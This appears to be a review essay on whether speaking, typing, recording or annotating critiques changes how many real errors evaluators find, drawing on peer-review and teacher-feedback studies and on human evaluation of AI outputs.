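# How speaking, writing, drawing or editing a critique affects the errors people find in AI outputs

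## What a critique is, and how its medium could matter

A critique is a statement of what is wrong with a piece of work, with or without an explanation or a proposed fix. Its medium is the form in which an evaluator, a person who judges the outputs of AI models, gives it. Some evaluators speak their critiques and some type them. Others mark a passage, rewrite it themselves, or start from a draft by an AI critic. The medium might affect how many errors an evaluator finds, how fully the evaluator explains them, or how useful the proposed fixes are. Improving one of these may not improve the others.

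### Why people critique AI outputs

Developers collect human judgements to train and test models. A common training signal is the preference pair, two outputs for one request with a label showing which is better but not why. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3* that scores for separate qualities help only a little, since a low score for factual correctness does not show where the mistake is in an answer that may run to thousands of words. So their team at NVIDIA asked for typed feedback in the annotators' own words. The project drew on more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries. Three to five of them commented on each answer, in 2 to 10 sentences, and other annotators then edited some of the answers to follow the comments. The team trained one model on the comments to write feedback and another on the edits to revise answers.

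If every evaluator misses an error, it enters such data as acceptable work, and a model trained on the data may learn to repeat it. In a test, the same miss inflates the model's score. To filter out careless judgements, Wang and colleagues kept the three comments on each answer that agreed most about its overall helpfulness. They dropped the item if even those three were far apart, because a gap that large typically suggested that someone had overlooked or misunderstood something important. Early feedback had suggested to them that lone dissenters were usually mistaken. But the filter also removes a lone dissenter who is right, such as one annotator in five who spots a subtle error in an answer the other four call perfect.

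### The parts of a critique

In a complete critique, the evaluator notices that something is wrong, says where, explains why and proposes a fix. Many useful critiques skip some of these steps. "Confusing paragraph", for example, names a problem but leaves the fix to the author. An evaluator who writes "Put this sentence first", or who corrects the answer without comment, shows where to make a change and what it should be, but doesn't explain the problem.

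Patchan, Charney and Schunn (2009), in *A validation study of students’ end comments*, counted these parts in reviews of 24 draft essays from a US history course. About six fellow students, the history instructor and a writing instructor had reviewed each essay, making 187 reviews in total. The researchers split the reviews into single-idea segments, an average of 7.2 per review. Two judges coded the segments independently and discussed their disagreements. They first separated summary, praise and criticism. For each criticism, they then recorded whether it named a problem, offered a solution or did both, whether the author could easily find the passage it referred to, and whether the reviewer had explained the problem or the solution. They did not count empty or circular explanations.

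| Share of criticisms that... | History instructor | Writing instructor | Students | Agreement between judges (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| name the problem | 85% | 26% | 69% | 0.78 |
| offer a solution | 51% | 95% | 62% | 0.78 |
| give a findable place | 61% | 51% | 49% | 0.63 |
| explain the problem, where they name one | 53% | 46% | 34% | 0.54 |
| explain the solution, where they offer one | 34% | 49% | 31% | 0.58 |

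Kappa measures how far independent judges agree when they assess the same items. It is 0 when they agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two judges agreed least about explanations, so a finding that one medium brings "fuller explanations" tends to rest on less reliable measurement than a finding about whether reviewers named a problem.

The two instructors wrote reviews of similar length (369 and 347 words) with similar numbers of criticisms, but they critiqued in nearly opposite ways. Because reviewers can differ this much within one medium, a comparison of media needs to use the same reviewers in each medium or assign reviewers to media at random.

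The judges also coded what each comment was about. Comments on ideas, argument, evidence or organisation address higher-order concerns, and comments on spelling, grammar, punctuation or formatting address lower-order concerns. Patchan and colleagues used slightly different labels for much the same split. Of the students' solutions, 26% dealt with low-level prose, compared with 6% of the instructors', although the instructions had told everyone to leave typos and simple grammar alone unless they interfered with the argument.

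Patchan and colleagues found that students wrote fewer words per review than instructors (272 against 358), but the number of ideas they raised did not differ significantly (7.8 against 6.9). These counts don't measure whether the comments were correct, because the study looked only at their form. Under its scheme, a reviewer could get full credit for locating, explaining and proposing a fix for a problem that does not exist.

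### Counting errors

Judging whether a critique is right takes a separate step. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated 951 critiques of arguments about philosophy, politics and AI safety to test how well AI models judge reasoning. They scored clarity, correctness and strength (how far the attack succeeds) separately. One position claims to derive a moral "ought" from two facts: that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is wrong because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three human raters all gave it 1.0 for clarity and at most 0.2 for correctness, but the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave it 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 for strength. A clear, confident objection can be mistaken for a good one,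 and human readers could make this mistake too.

The number of comments in a critique can also differ from the number of problems it raises. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of peer reviews of scientific papers, offers a usable rule for counting problems, in which one claim is one distinct problem that the reviewed paper's authors would answer with one fix or one reply. Restatements of a problem within a review count as a single claim, and a long bullet point is split only if its parts need different fixes. Praise is not counted, and a question counts only if it implies a defect or a missing result. Such a rule matters a good deal for spoken critiques, because people repeat themselves when they talk.

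Once a researcher has a list of distinct reported errors and knows which of them are real, three quantities follow:

- detection rate = real errors reported ÷ errors really present
- precision = real errors reported ÷ all errors reported
- false alarms = all errors reported − real errors reported

Measuring detection rate, also called recall, requires knowing how many errors the work contains. Researchers can add errors on purpose, called seeded errors, and count how many a reviewer finds, or they can rely on a reference list of errors. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) uses reference critiques and has language models do the checking. It defines recall as the share of the points in a reference critique that a new critique also contains, and precision as the share of the new critique's statements that are factual. If the reference critique misses an error, a reviewer who also misses it can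 still get perfect recall.

Here is an invented example. An AI model's answer contains 8 errors. One evaluator reviews it aloud and another by typing.

| Invented example, 8 errors present | Spoken review | Typed review |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 12 | 6 |
| Errors reported | 6 | 6 |
| Real errors among them | 4 | 5 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 |
| Detection rate | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.50 | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 |
| Precision | 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67 | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 |

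The spoken review has twice as many comments but finds fewer of the real errors. Its six extra comments could be restatements, praise or thinking aloud. It would rank higher by number of comments and tie by number of reported errors, real or not. The numbers could as easily have favoured speech, and one pair of reviews would be weak evidence either way, because with 8 errors present, finding one more raises the detection rate by 0.125, which is the whole gap between the two reviewers.

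Neither rate is enough alone. An evaluator who flags every sentence will miss almost nothing but raise many false alarms, while one who reports a single obvious mistake has perfect precision but a detection rate of 1 in 8. The usual compromise is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two rates, which is 0.57 for the spoken review and 0.71 for the typed one. F1 gives a missed error and a false alarm the same weight, which makes little sense if the missed error is a wrong drug dose.

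### What changes with the medium

Speaking and typing differ in several ways at once. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message*, a review of research on how consumers communicate, separates the modality (speech or writing) from the device and from the channel, such as a phone call or an email. Speech is faster to produce, but it normally vanishes as it is spoken, while writing stays on the page for the writer to reread. Writing is also easier to edit. Someone composing an email can change one word, whereas someone unhappy with a voicemail has to record the whole message again.

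These properties can combine in different ways. A voicemail is speech with no live partner, and it leaves a record. Two people typing in a chat window are close to having a conversation. A reviewer who dictates a critique and then corrects the transcript has the speed of speech and the chance to reread and revise that writing gives. When a study finds a difference between spoken and written critiques, the cause could be any of the properties the researchers changed, and they have often changed several at once.

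Some properties of a medium matter more for critique than for ordinary messages. One is anchoring, which means attaching a comment to a marked place in the work. It saves the reviewer from having to describe the location, as a speaker without a pointer must ("the third paragraph, where it mentions the treaty"). Anchoring may also draw attention to small things. Patchan and colleagues studied comments at the end of an essay and suspected that margin notes would deal less with the flow of the argument, which extends beyond any single sentence a reviewer could mark.

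Set fields also affect attention. A form with separate boxes for the error, the reason and the fix reminds the reviewer of parts that are easy to leave out, and perhaps discourages comments that fit no box. Even brief guidance can change how people revise. Patchan and colleagues cite a 1991 experiment in which students who received eight minutes of instruction on revising a text as a whole made more global changes than students who were only told to improve it. A fair comparison of speech and typing would therefore give both groups the same prompts.

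Tone of voice can convey how serious or doubtful an objection is, and a plain transcript loses most of that. Because a live partner can ask what the reviewer means, Patchan and colleagues thought that reviewers might give more explanations and solutions face to face. Speakers seem to keep a listener in mind even without a partner. According to *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message*, people who talk to a virtual assistant imagine an audience and its reaction. An evaluator who is alone while recording a critique of a chatbot's answer may do something similar.

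### How fast people speak and type

Speed is the only property that has been measured well. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages*, Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues (2016) had 48 university students copy short phrases on an iPhone, by voice and by touchscreen keyboard. The average speed in English was 153 words a minute by voice and 52 by keyboard, and in Mandarin it was 123 by voice and 43 by keyboard. These figures include time spent correcting mistakes. Slightly more errors remained in the spoken text than in the typed text (0.55% against 0.35% in English).

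Ruan and colleagues had students copy phrases of about five words in a quiet room, so that thinking time would not affect the comparison. That makes sense for testing a keyboard, but it leaves out most of what a reviewer does. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) included some of that thinking by asking 28 participants to make up a sentence connecting three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. Participants still spoke at about 117 words a minute, compared with 35 for typing. But speech cut the total time per sentence by only 29%, from 29.2 to 20.8 seconds, because speakers took 10.96 seconds to start and typists took 5.28. Several participants said they had to have the sentence ready before they spoke. For copying, 27 of the 28 preferred speech, but for composing, 14 preferred typing and 12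 preferred speech.

None of these speeds came from desktop typing. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, collected data from 168,960 volunteers, nearly all on desktop or laptop keyboards. They averaged 51.6 words a minute, with a standard deviation of 20.2. It looks like a coincidence that this matches the average for the phone typists of Ruan and colleagues, so it doesn't establish that speech is three times as fast at a desk too. Ruan's students typed faster on phones than people in earlier studies, and Dhakal's volunteers came from a website for typing tests, where they also copied sentences. None of the three teams timed the same people speaking and typing at a desktop keyboard. The fastest tenth of the volunteers typed above roughly 78 words a minute, and for them speech at 153 would be about twice as fast.

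Speaking a comment instead of typing it might save an evaluator roughly a minute, not counting any extra planning. The average comment in HelpSteer3 has 438 characters, or about 88 words at the usual five characters to a word. Typing that takes about 1 minute 40 seconds at the desktop average, and speaking it would take around 35 seconds at the phone rate. Cooper and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to rate one critique of a short text, a task that involves reading and judging but little writing. If evaluators of AI outputs work at a similar pace, producing words takes up only a small part of their time.

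### Two expectations

Media richness theory gives one reason to expect better critiques from speech. Richard Daft and Robert Lengel introduced it in 1986 to describe communication inside organisations. They called a medium rich if it can change someone's understanding within a given time. Rich media carry several cues at once, allow quick replies, have a personal focus and use natural language. Face-to-face talk ranks near the top and written text well below it. The theory predicts that rich media suit equivocal messages, which people could easily misread, while lean media are good enough for clear ones. A short note would therefore be enough to point out a wrong date. But discussion would work better for explaining how an answer leaves a false impression when all its sentences are true, because that is much harder to explain in writing.

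Much of the empirical research on the theory examined which medium managers choose, not what happened after they used it. More fundamentally, the theory is about passing on a point the sender already has, so it most directly supports a prediction about explanations and fixes. It applies to detecting errors only if something in the exchange, such as a partner's question, prompts the reviewer to look at the work again.

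The opposing view is that writing helps reviewers by giving them more chance to deliberate. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message* argues that speakers often talk nearly as fast as they think and can hold only a limited amount in memory, while writers have time to plan and can revise the text in front of them. The studies it draws on found writing better organised, more analytical and less repetitive than speech. A reviewer who has to type an objection might reread the passage, see that it was right, and delete the complaint, which would raise precision.

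It is much less clear whether this would raise the detection rate, since the slower pace would have to turn up errors that the reviewer had not yet seen. Because typing is slow, a reviewer may also leave out a real but minor error. The same review reports that people write shorter and less detailed messages on phones than on computers, and attributes this partly to effort. The planning times from Foley and colleagues further complicate the comparison, because their speakers also deliberated, but did so before the first word. However, planning a sentence about a boy and a boat is very different from checking an answer for mistakes.

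The two expectations can both hold, since speech could bring fuller explanations of the hard problems while typing brings fewer false alarms from the same reviewers on the same output. They conflict over detection, where the result probably depends mainly on whether reviewers use the time that speech saves to reread the answer or to move on to the next one. The medium should matter less for glaring errors. *How Communication Mediums Shape the Message* makes a similar exception for content that comes to mind easily, which people produce whether or not they have time to deliberate.

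## Spoken and written comments on drafts by colleagues and fellow students

### Early experiments on annotating documents

By the late 1980s some office systems let people attach voice recordings to a document, and researchers began to compare these with written notes. *Expressive richness* (Chalfonte, Fish and Kraut, 1991) compared speech with text as media for revision. *RichReview* (Yoon, Chen and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a tool for commenting by voice, pen and pointing, summarises that experiment and further work by Kraut. It reports that spoken comments suited problems of structure and meaning better than written ones did, as media richness theory would predict, and that people like to write by hand for light copyediting.

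Yoon and colleagues also call speech a uniquely strong medium for identifying high-level problems. This claim goes further than the evidence they cite, which is about describing and explaining problems, not noticing them.

Writers might find spoken comments harder to use, even if reviewers find them easier to make. Neuwirth, Chandhok and Charney (1994), in *Distributed collaborative writing*, studied both reviewers and writers. Voice recordings are awkward to work with, so the researchers first designed an interface to make them easier to use. They then paired writers with reviewers who either spoke or wrote their comments, and the writers revised from those comments. The writers found the spoken comments usable. The effect of the medium depended on the type of comment, and each medium seemed to have its own advantages.

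Cho, Schunn and Charney (2006) describe that experiment, which Charney helped run, in more detail in *Commenting on Writing*. The participants were computer scientists. Those who spoke were more fluent and used more language that softens criticism, such as qualifiers. Writers rated them as more likeable and as having more integrity. Yoon and colleagues add that speaking produced more detailed explanations. A writer who likes the reviewer may be more willing to accept a comment, including a mistaken one. Softening a criticism also adds words, so a spoken comment can be longer than a written one without explaining more.

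Voice comments stayed rare. Yoon and colleagues point out that ethnographic studies of writing never mention the audio comments that word processors offer. They suspect voice comments are rare partly because speech is slower to take in than text and harder to search.

Spoken comments can be inconvenient for the reviewer too. In *Experiences with Voice annotation for commenting a document*, Swinehart (1986) described recording comments on a colleague's system at Xerox. Recording a thought generally took longer than typing it, mostly because editing was clumsy, and the comments went better when Swinehart typed them first. Later software removed some of these obstacles. In RichReview, for example, the listener sees a transcript and the sound wave, and can tap a word to hear the recording from that point.

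### Recorded and written reviews at Duke University

Reynolds and Russell, who taught writing at Duke University, noticed that they made fuller comments when they recorded their feedback as audio, and wondered whether students would too. *Can You Hear Us Now?* (2008) describes their test of this in three sections of a first-year writing course they taught in the spring of 2007.

They randomly assigned the students in each section to two groups. For the first assignment, students in one group recorded reviews of two classmates' drafts, while students in the other group wrote theirs. The groups swapped media for the second assignment. Every draft received one recorded and one written review. The main strength of the design is that the same students used both media, so a few unusually talkative people could not easily produce a difference between recorded and written reviews.

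Both groups had nearly the same instructions. Students were to read the draft twice, take notes, and spend about an hour on each review. The teachers told them to ask the author questions instead of fixing the paper, and specifically not to rewrite sentences or suggest replacement words. The experiment therefore can't show whether speaking or writing leads to better fixes.

Two raters listened to or read 36 recorded and 39 written reviews. They classified each comment as a higher-order or lower-order concern, and as specific or generic. A specific comment referred explicitly to the language of the draft or to a place in it. The raters ignored pure praise and counted repeated comments on one issue only once, similar to the rule for counting problems in *Twice-Told Critiques*.

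| Type of comment | Recorded reviews compared with written | p-value | Correlation between the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order | 4 more per review | below 0.001 | 0.83 |
| Lower-order | about 2 more | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Specific | almost 6 more | below 0.001 | 0.91 |
| Generic | no significant difference | 0.26 | 0.50 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the medium had no effect. A correlation of 1 would mean that the raters' counts rose and fell together perfectly, though one rater could still consistently count more than the other. One rater did count more lower-order concerns here, averaging 2.5 per review compared with the other's 0.9.

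In a survey that 32 of the students answered, 72% preferred giving written feedback to recording it, usually because they could organise their ideas better in writing. Some who preferred recording said it was quicker, or that they could criticise without seeming offensive. When their own drafts were reviewed, 73% preferred to receive written reviews and 79% found those more helpful for revising, although 68% thought the recordings focused more on higher-order concerns.

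The preference for written reviews is unusual. Mrkich and Sommers (2016), in *Audio Response to Student Writing*, surveyed research, mostly on teachers' audio feedback, and found that students very rarely preferred written comments. The preference also seems at odds with the result of Neuwirth and colleagues, whose writers could use spoken comments well enough, though with an interface designed for spoken comments. The Duke students got an audio file, and several wrote out its contents before they could start revising.

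### Comments per word

The recordings lasted 10 minutes on average, with a range of 2 to 30, and the written reviews averaged 496 words. Reynolds and Russell did not report the recordings' word counts. At 150 words a minute, close to the speed Ruan and colleagues measured for English phone dictation, a 10-minute recording would contain about 1,500 words, roughly three times as many as the average written review.

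The published averages are enough to estimate how many comments each kind of review contained. Across all 75 reviews, one rater counted 10.7 comments per review and the other 8.1, so the average is 9.4. If written reviews had *w* comments on average and recordings had 6 more, then:

*w* + 6 × (36 ÷ 75) = 9.4

This gives about 6.5 comments in a written review and 12.5 in a recorded one. The same calculation works for each type of comment.

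| Estimate per review | Recorded | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-order comments | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Lower-order comments | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| All comments | 12.5 | 6.5 |
| Words | 1,500 (assumed) | 496 |
| Comments per 100 words | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Words per comment | 120 | 76 |

So the students used about three times as many words to make about twice as many comments. The exact ratio depends on how fast they spoke, but speech probably took more words per comment than writing. The two would have been equal only if the students had averaged about 95 words a minute, pauses included. Participants in Foley and colleagues' study, who had to make up their own sentences, spoke at about 117 words a minute once they had started.

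The extra words in each spoken comment may have explained the problem more fully, as Reynolds and Russell felt their own recordings did. They may also have been softening, praise or repetition, which the raters left out of the comment counts but which still take up time in a recording. Some were probably signposts, since the handout suggested that speakers announce each topic before discussing it. Unlike Patchan and colleagues, Reynolds and Russell did not code explanations separately, so their data can't show whether the students explained more when they spoke.

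Making fewer comments per word isn't necessarily a drawback for reviewers, who are limited by time rather than word count. At the average desktop speed that Dhakal and colleagues measured, typing 496 words takes just under 10 minutes, about as long as the average recording. Those typists were copying sentences, and composing a review must take longer. The students therefore probably made at least twice as many comments per minute of speaking as per minute of writing. But nobody timed them, and speakers who planned or rehearsed would have saved less time. In the survey, 60% of the students said that writing was the more efficient way to do a good job.

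Spoken comments take longer for the recipient, who can read a 496-word review in two or three minutes but needs 10 to hear a recording. Someone who has to go through many reviews would notice the difference.

### Did speech draw attention to bigger problems?

Reynolds and Russell had predicted that students would focus more on higher-order concerns when they spoke their comments than when they wrote them. They had noticed that they paid less attention to spelling and grammar in their own recordings, because missing commas are dull to talk about and easy to fix in writing. The students' recordings contained more higher-order comments, and Reynolds and Russell concluded that this supported their prediction.

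But the recordings contained more lower-order comments too. By the estimates above, higher-order concerns made up about 89% of the comments in written reviews and 78% in recorded ones, though these percentages are rough because the raters' counts of lower-order concerns were so far apart. The students seem to have made more comments of both kinds when speaking, and the data show no sign that speaking shifted their attention from lower-order to higher-order concerns.

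There is better evidence that spoken comments are more often specific than written ones, with estimated shares of about 85% and 71%. This is a little surprising, because someone typing can easily quote the draft, while a speaker has to describe the place in words. Perhaps the speakers went through the draft paragraph by paragraph and named each place as they commented on it.

*Effect of Interface Style in Peer Review Comments for UML Designs*, which compared ways to review software diagrams, also found that the medium affected the form of the comments more than their level. Reviewers at a desktop computer used words more often, while reviewers with a tablet or paper more often drew marks without words. None of the three media led to mostly high-level or mostly low-level comments.

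### Other explanations for the extra comments

The raters knew which reviews students had recorded, because they had to listen to them. If they expected recordings to be richer, as the two teachers did, they may have been more generous about what counted as a separate comment. They may also have missed repetitions, which are harder to check for in a recording than on a page because the rater has to remember or replay what the speaker said perhaps eight minutes earlier. Transcripts would have made passages easier to compare and made it less obvious which reviews were spoken.

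Many reviews are also missing from the analysis. Judging by the survey's response rate, the three sections had about 35 students, who should have produced around 140 reviews. Reynolds and Russell used only the 75 that students had uploaded to the course website, excluding those sent by email. Some students therefore contributed an uneven mix of recorded and written reviews, which reduces the benefit of the swap. Nobody checked whether the missing recordings were worse than the missing written reviews, though there is no particular reason to think they were.

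The statistical test also treated all 75 reviews as independent, although each student could contribute two in each medium, and a student who makes many comments in one review will tend to make many in the next. In the worst case, where a student's two reviews in one medium are near copies of each other, the effective sample would be half as large. The test statistic for higher-order concerns would then fall from 4.98 to about 3.5, which is still strong evidence of a difference. For lower-order concerns it would fall from 2.54 to about 1.8, just below the usual threshold for significance.

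A more serious limitation is that nobody judged whether the comments were right. Reynolds and Russell acknowledge that quantity is only one way to assess a review, but consider it a meaningful proxy for quality. The proxy holds if the six extra comments identified real problems, which would mean a higher detection rate, but not if they were weak complaints that a reviewer would have deleted when writing, which would mean lower precision. One student who preferred writing described having time to think instead of "feeling pressure to word things correctly the first time", which suggests that reviewers did at least some filtering when they wrote.

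The design would have made this fairly easy to check. Each draft had a recorded and a written review, so a teacher could have listed the draft's real problems and counted how many appeared in each review.

It is also unclear how far the experiment compared speaking with writing. The teachers told all the students to take notes while reading, and suggested that those recording their comments organise their notes first. One student complained of having to write the comments down before recording them. Students who worked this way would find the problems while reading and taking notes, so the medium would mostly affect how many of those problems they reported. The extra comments would then come more from fuller reporting than from noticing more problems.

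More comments are not always welcome. The handout warned that a list of fifteen things to work on might overwhelm a classmate, and the average recording had nearly that many.

### Peer review by screen recording

Reviewers who record their screen can speak and point at the same time, so they don't need to describe where a problem is. In *Commenting with Camtasia* (2017), Silva had students in two first-year writing classes review each other's essays this way, using Camtasia, a program that records the screen and the user's voice. Thirteen students made 34 videos, averaging about 4 minutes each, which Silva divided into 225 comments.

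Silva concluded that the students did discuss higher-order concerns, but mostly in generic terms, such as asking for more detail or examples without connecting the request to any claim in the essay. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Duke finding that recorded reviews had more specific comments, because the studies defined "specific" differently. Reynolds and Russell counted a comment as specific if it referred to something in the text, while Silva required it to engage with the essay's claims and evidence and offer concrete steps for revision. "Your third paragraph needs more examples" is specific under the Duke definition but would probably be generic under Silva's, so the Duke students may have been just as vague about what to do.

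Silva had no comparison group that gave only written reviews, so the videos can't show whether typed comments would have been better. But reviewers varied widely even within the same medium. In one class, a third-year and a fourth-year student together made 60 comments, as many as five first- and second-year students combined. Specific higher-order remarks appeared in 97% of the older pair's comments and 37% of the younger students'. With only two people in the older group, this difference may reflect those two students more than their experience. Two third-year students in the other class did no better than their younger classmates.

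In that second class, Silva compared reviews of two essays written about three weeks apart. The share of comments with a specific higher-order remark rose from 24% to 48%, while the share with a generic one fell from about half to 32%. The medium was the same both times, so the change must have come from practice, teaching between the essays or the essays themselves.

The students also found recording stressful. They had to operate the software, answer the review questions, find passages again and watch their tone while talking. Several worried about sounding harsh, and one "didn't want to sound dumb". Only 3 of the 19 who answered a survey reported no technical problems. When students received videos about their own drafts, they enjoyed them at first but became impatient when they had to search the timeline for each point while revising.

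### Written first, spoken second

In a more recent classroom report, *Listening, Reading, Reflecting*, Wheeler (2026) asked community college students for a written peer review and later for a second one as narrated slides, with the same questions both times. The written reviews were polite and general, while the spoken ones contained more explanations and more suggestions that an author could act on. For example, one student wrote that a classmate's thesis was more of a statement than an argument, without elaborating. In a spoken review, a student said that a thesis seemed too broad and asked which aspects of student motivation the paper would cover. Because the spoken reviews came second, practice may explain some of the difference.

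Wheeler didn't count anything, and all the students spoke second, after a first review from which they had presumably learned something. Silva's second class improved modestly from one round to the next without changing medium, so practice or teaching could explain at least part of the difference Wheeler saw. Having half the class speak first, as at Duke, would have separated the effect of the medium from that of practice or teaching.

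Van den Berg, Admiraal and Pilot (2006) also compared written and oral feedback between students. According to Wheeler, they found that written comments mostly evaluated the finished product and rarely explained the judgement or proposed a revision, while oral feedback dealt more with the process of writing and gave more guidance on how to revise. If this is right, the spoken comments were more complete critiques, with reasons and fixes as well as verdicts, a difference the Duke counts don't measure.

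Wheeler's account needs some caution, however, because it describes written comments as focusing on content and style instead of structure, then a few lines later associates written feedback with structural issues. It also reports that Reynolds and Russell found fewer comments in speech, when they found more. Silva wrongly reports that students in the same experiment were more likely to focus on lower-order concerns when they wrote.

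### Speaking in front of a class

All the spoken comments counted so far came from people making recordings. When people spoke up in a room instead, written comments did better. *Modes of feedback in design review process* (Vasquez, Kwan and colleagues, 2017) studied 60 students in an engineering design course at Harvey Mudd College. Teams presented unfinished prototypes, and their classmates responded either in a question period or on written forms. Every student experienced both during the course.

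The students agreed more strongly that they had received enough feedback when it was in writing. They were also more likely to say that aspects of the design that needed improvement had been missed in the question period. Both differences were highly significant, but they are based on ratings from 1 to 5, not on counts of flaws. The teams could not have known about a flaw that nobody pointed out in either medium, so at best their ratings show that people raised problems on the written forms that they had not raised in the question period.

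Vasquez and colleagues suspect that people hold back criticism in public because it may harm a friendship or invite retaliation when their own turn comes. Women rated the written feedback as more candid than the spoken feedback, while men's ratings showed no significant difference. Another, simpler explanation is that only one person can speak at a time in a question period, but twenty people can fill in a form at once. The Duke students recorded their reviews alone, some for as long as half an hour, so they didn't have to compete for time or criticise anyone in front of an audience.

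## Teachers' recorded and written feedback

Teachers usually have much more practice than students at finding errors in other people's work. Many have tried recording their feedback, and most of the research on this is about whether students liked the recordings or learned from them. Fewer studies compare teachers' recorded comments with their written ones, although that comparison is more relevant to how speaking or writing affects a critique.

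### Five tutors marking laboratory reports

Chalmers, MacCallum and colleagues (2014), in *Audio feedback*, compared written and audio feedback in an experiment at Edinburgh Napier University. Sixty first-year biology students, half of their year group, volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned 30 to receive written feedback on sections of a laboratory report and 30 to receive audio files. All five tutors on the course used both media. They knew the aims of the study and that the researchers would transcribe their recordings, but not that anyone would analyse their language.

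In the samples the researchers analysed, the recordings averaged 482 words and the written feedback 94, a ratio of five to one, compared with roughly three to one for the students at Duke. The tutors varied a great deal, however. One made recordings of almost 900 words and also wrote more than twice as much as the others.

Some of the extra words were filler or told the student which section the tutor was discussing. The tutors may also have spent longer on the recordings. Saying 482 words takes a little over three minutes at 150 words a minute, while typing 94 takes just under two at the average desktop speed. One tutor had to write the feedback out before recording it, which doubled the work. Another said "the temptation with written feedback is to make it short".

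The instructions may have added to this temptation. The tutors wrote their feedback on a form with set categories, though they could add other comments. For recordings, they had some guidelines on matters such as length but could otherwise speak as they wished. Part of the difference in length could therefore come from the form.

### What the extra words contained

Chalmers and colleagues sorted the comments into eight categories. Identifying an error means only pointing it out, as in "No explanation of the analysis of raw results". Correcting an error means telling the student what to do instead, such as quoting numbers in the results. Explaining a misunderstanding means also giving the reason.

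| Category | Audio average | Written average | Difference in number of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying errors | 7.3 | 4.2 | none reported as significant |
| Correcting errors | 7.6 | 8.5 | none reported as significant |
| Explaining misunderstandings | 0.8 | 0.2 | more in audio (p = 0.0025) |
| Demonstrating good practice | 3.1 | 0.04 | more in audio (p < 0.0001) |
| Giving praise | 6.3 | 4.6 | more in audio (p = 0.006) |
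| Justifying marks | 2.9 | 0.2 | more in audio (p < 0.0001) |
| Suggestions for future study | 0.4 | 0.5 | none reported as significant |
| Approaches to future work | 1.2 | 0.6 | more in writing (p = 0.008) |

The averages come from a chart that Chalmers and colleagues labelled as words per category. The label seems wrong, because the audio averages add up to about 30 and the written ones to about 19, far below 482 and 94 words. They would make more sense as numbers of comments, which would mean about 16 words per spoken comment and 5 per written one. But the p-values in the table come from a separate count of comments, and the two analyses give opposite results for approaches to future work, so the averages are only a rough guide.

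Most of the clear gains from audio were in comments about something other than the errors. The tutors praised more, showed students more of what they had done well, and said more about how they had arrived at the mark. They also explained misunderstandings more often, which was the only clear gain that makes a critique of an error more complete, but even the recordings averaged less than one such explanation per report in the chart. Correcting errors, the category closest to proposing a fix, was slightly more common in written feedback.

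Chalmers and colleagues could have missed a large benefit or a large loss from speech in how many errors the tutors pointed out or corrected. Their p-values for word counts fit a comparison of only five averages per medium, one for each tutor. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for identifying errors (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from about 4 fewer in audio to 10 more. For correcting errors, it runs from 8 fewer to 6 more.

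The researchers could have narrowed these ranges by comparing each tutor's recordings with the same tutor's written feedback. Instead, they used a test for unrelated groups, so differences between talkative and terse tutors made the effect of the medium harder to detect. Judging by the very small p-values, they seem to have treated each script as independent when they compared the number of comments, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

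### The same work marked in both media

Each student's report in this experiment received feedback in only one medium, so nobody could check whether a tutor who spoke had caught errors that a tutor who wrote would miss. Merry and Orsmond came closer in an earlier, smaller study, *Students’ Attitudes to and Usage of Academic Feedback Provided Via Audio Files* (2008). They recorded feedback on work by 15 of their biology students at Staffordshire University, and later marked the work of 12 of these students in the usual way, without referring to the recordings.

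The two tutors made 395 comments in the recordings and 359 in writing, or about 33 and 30 per student. That is only 10% more, whereas the students at Duke seem to have made nearly twice as many comments by speaking. Perhaps experienced markers make much the same points about a piece of work in either medium, and the medium mostly changes how they say them. Recording didn't save the tutors any time, although they thought it might with practice.

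The types of comment differed more. The written feedback had significantly more comments that identified errors, while the recordings had significantly more that demonstrated correct practice. The largest category in the recordings was comments that engaged students in thinking. Chalmers and colleagues left out this category because the laboratory reports were too short and simple for it.

The tutors seem to have found more errors when they wrote, but they always wrote second, after reading each piece closely enough to talk about it. A second reading could have turned up errors they had missed the first time, whatever the medium.

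The categories could also have produced the difference. One student described written feedback as "just a circle with a question mark", and said that in the recordings the tutors explained exactly what was wrong. A circle only identifies an error, but if a tutor talks about the same sentence and gives an example of how to write it, the comment could be counted as demonstrating correct practice instead. The tutors might then have noticed the same errors both times, and the written feedback would look better at identifying errors only because it was less complete. Merry and Orsmond could have settled this by matching the errors in each pair of critiques, but they compared only the totals in each category.

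### Grammar and organisation

Teachers seem to leave out small errors when they speak. In *Audio Feedback versus Written Feedback*, Cavanaugh and Song (2014) studied four writing instructors and seven students on an online course. Each student received written comments on a draft of one paper and recorded comments on a draft of another, then revised both. The instructors commented more on topic, thesis and organisation in the recordings, and more on grammar, punctuation and word choice in writing.

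One instructor, Susan, devoted more than half of the written comments to grammar, but didn't mention it in the recording for the same student, Laura. The recording covered paragraphs that ended on a quotation, citation style, the need for more sources and a weak conclusion. Laura later lost marks for grammatical errors that nobody had pointed out in the draft. Unless Laura introduced them while revising, a reviewer could have reported them. Susan may have noticed them but thought they were too dull or too awkward to read aloud, which is what the two teachers at Duke thought about missing commas.

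The comparison is weak because the written and recorded feedback was on different papers. One student, William, received written comments on early work that needed a lot of revision and a recording about a final essay that needed little. His written comments included a lot about organisation, which doesn't fit the general pattern. Only seven of the 57 invited students finished the study, so a single instructor's habits could account for much of the result.

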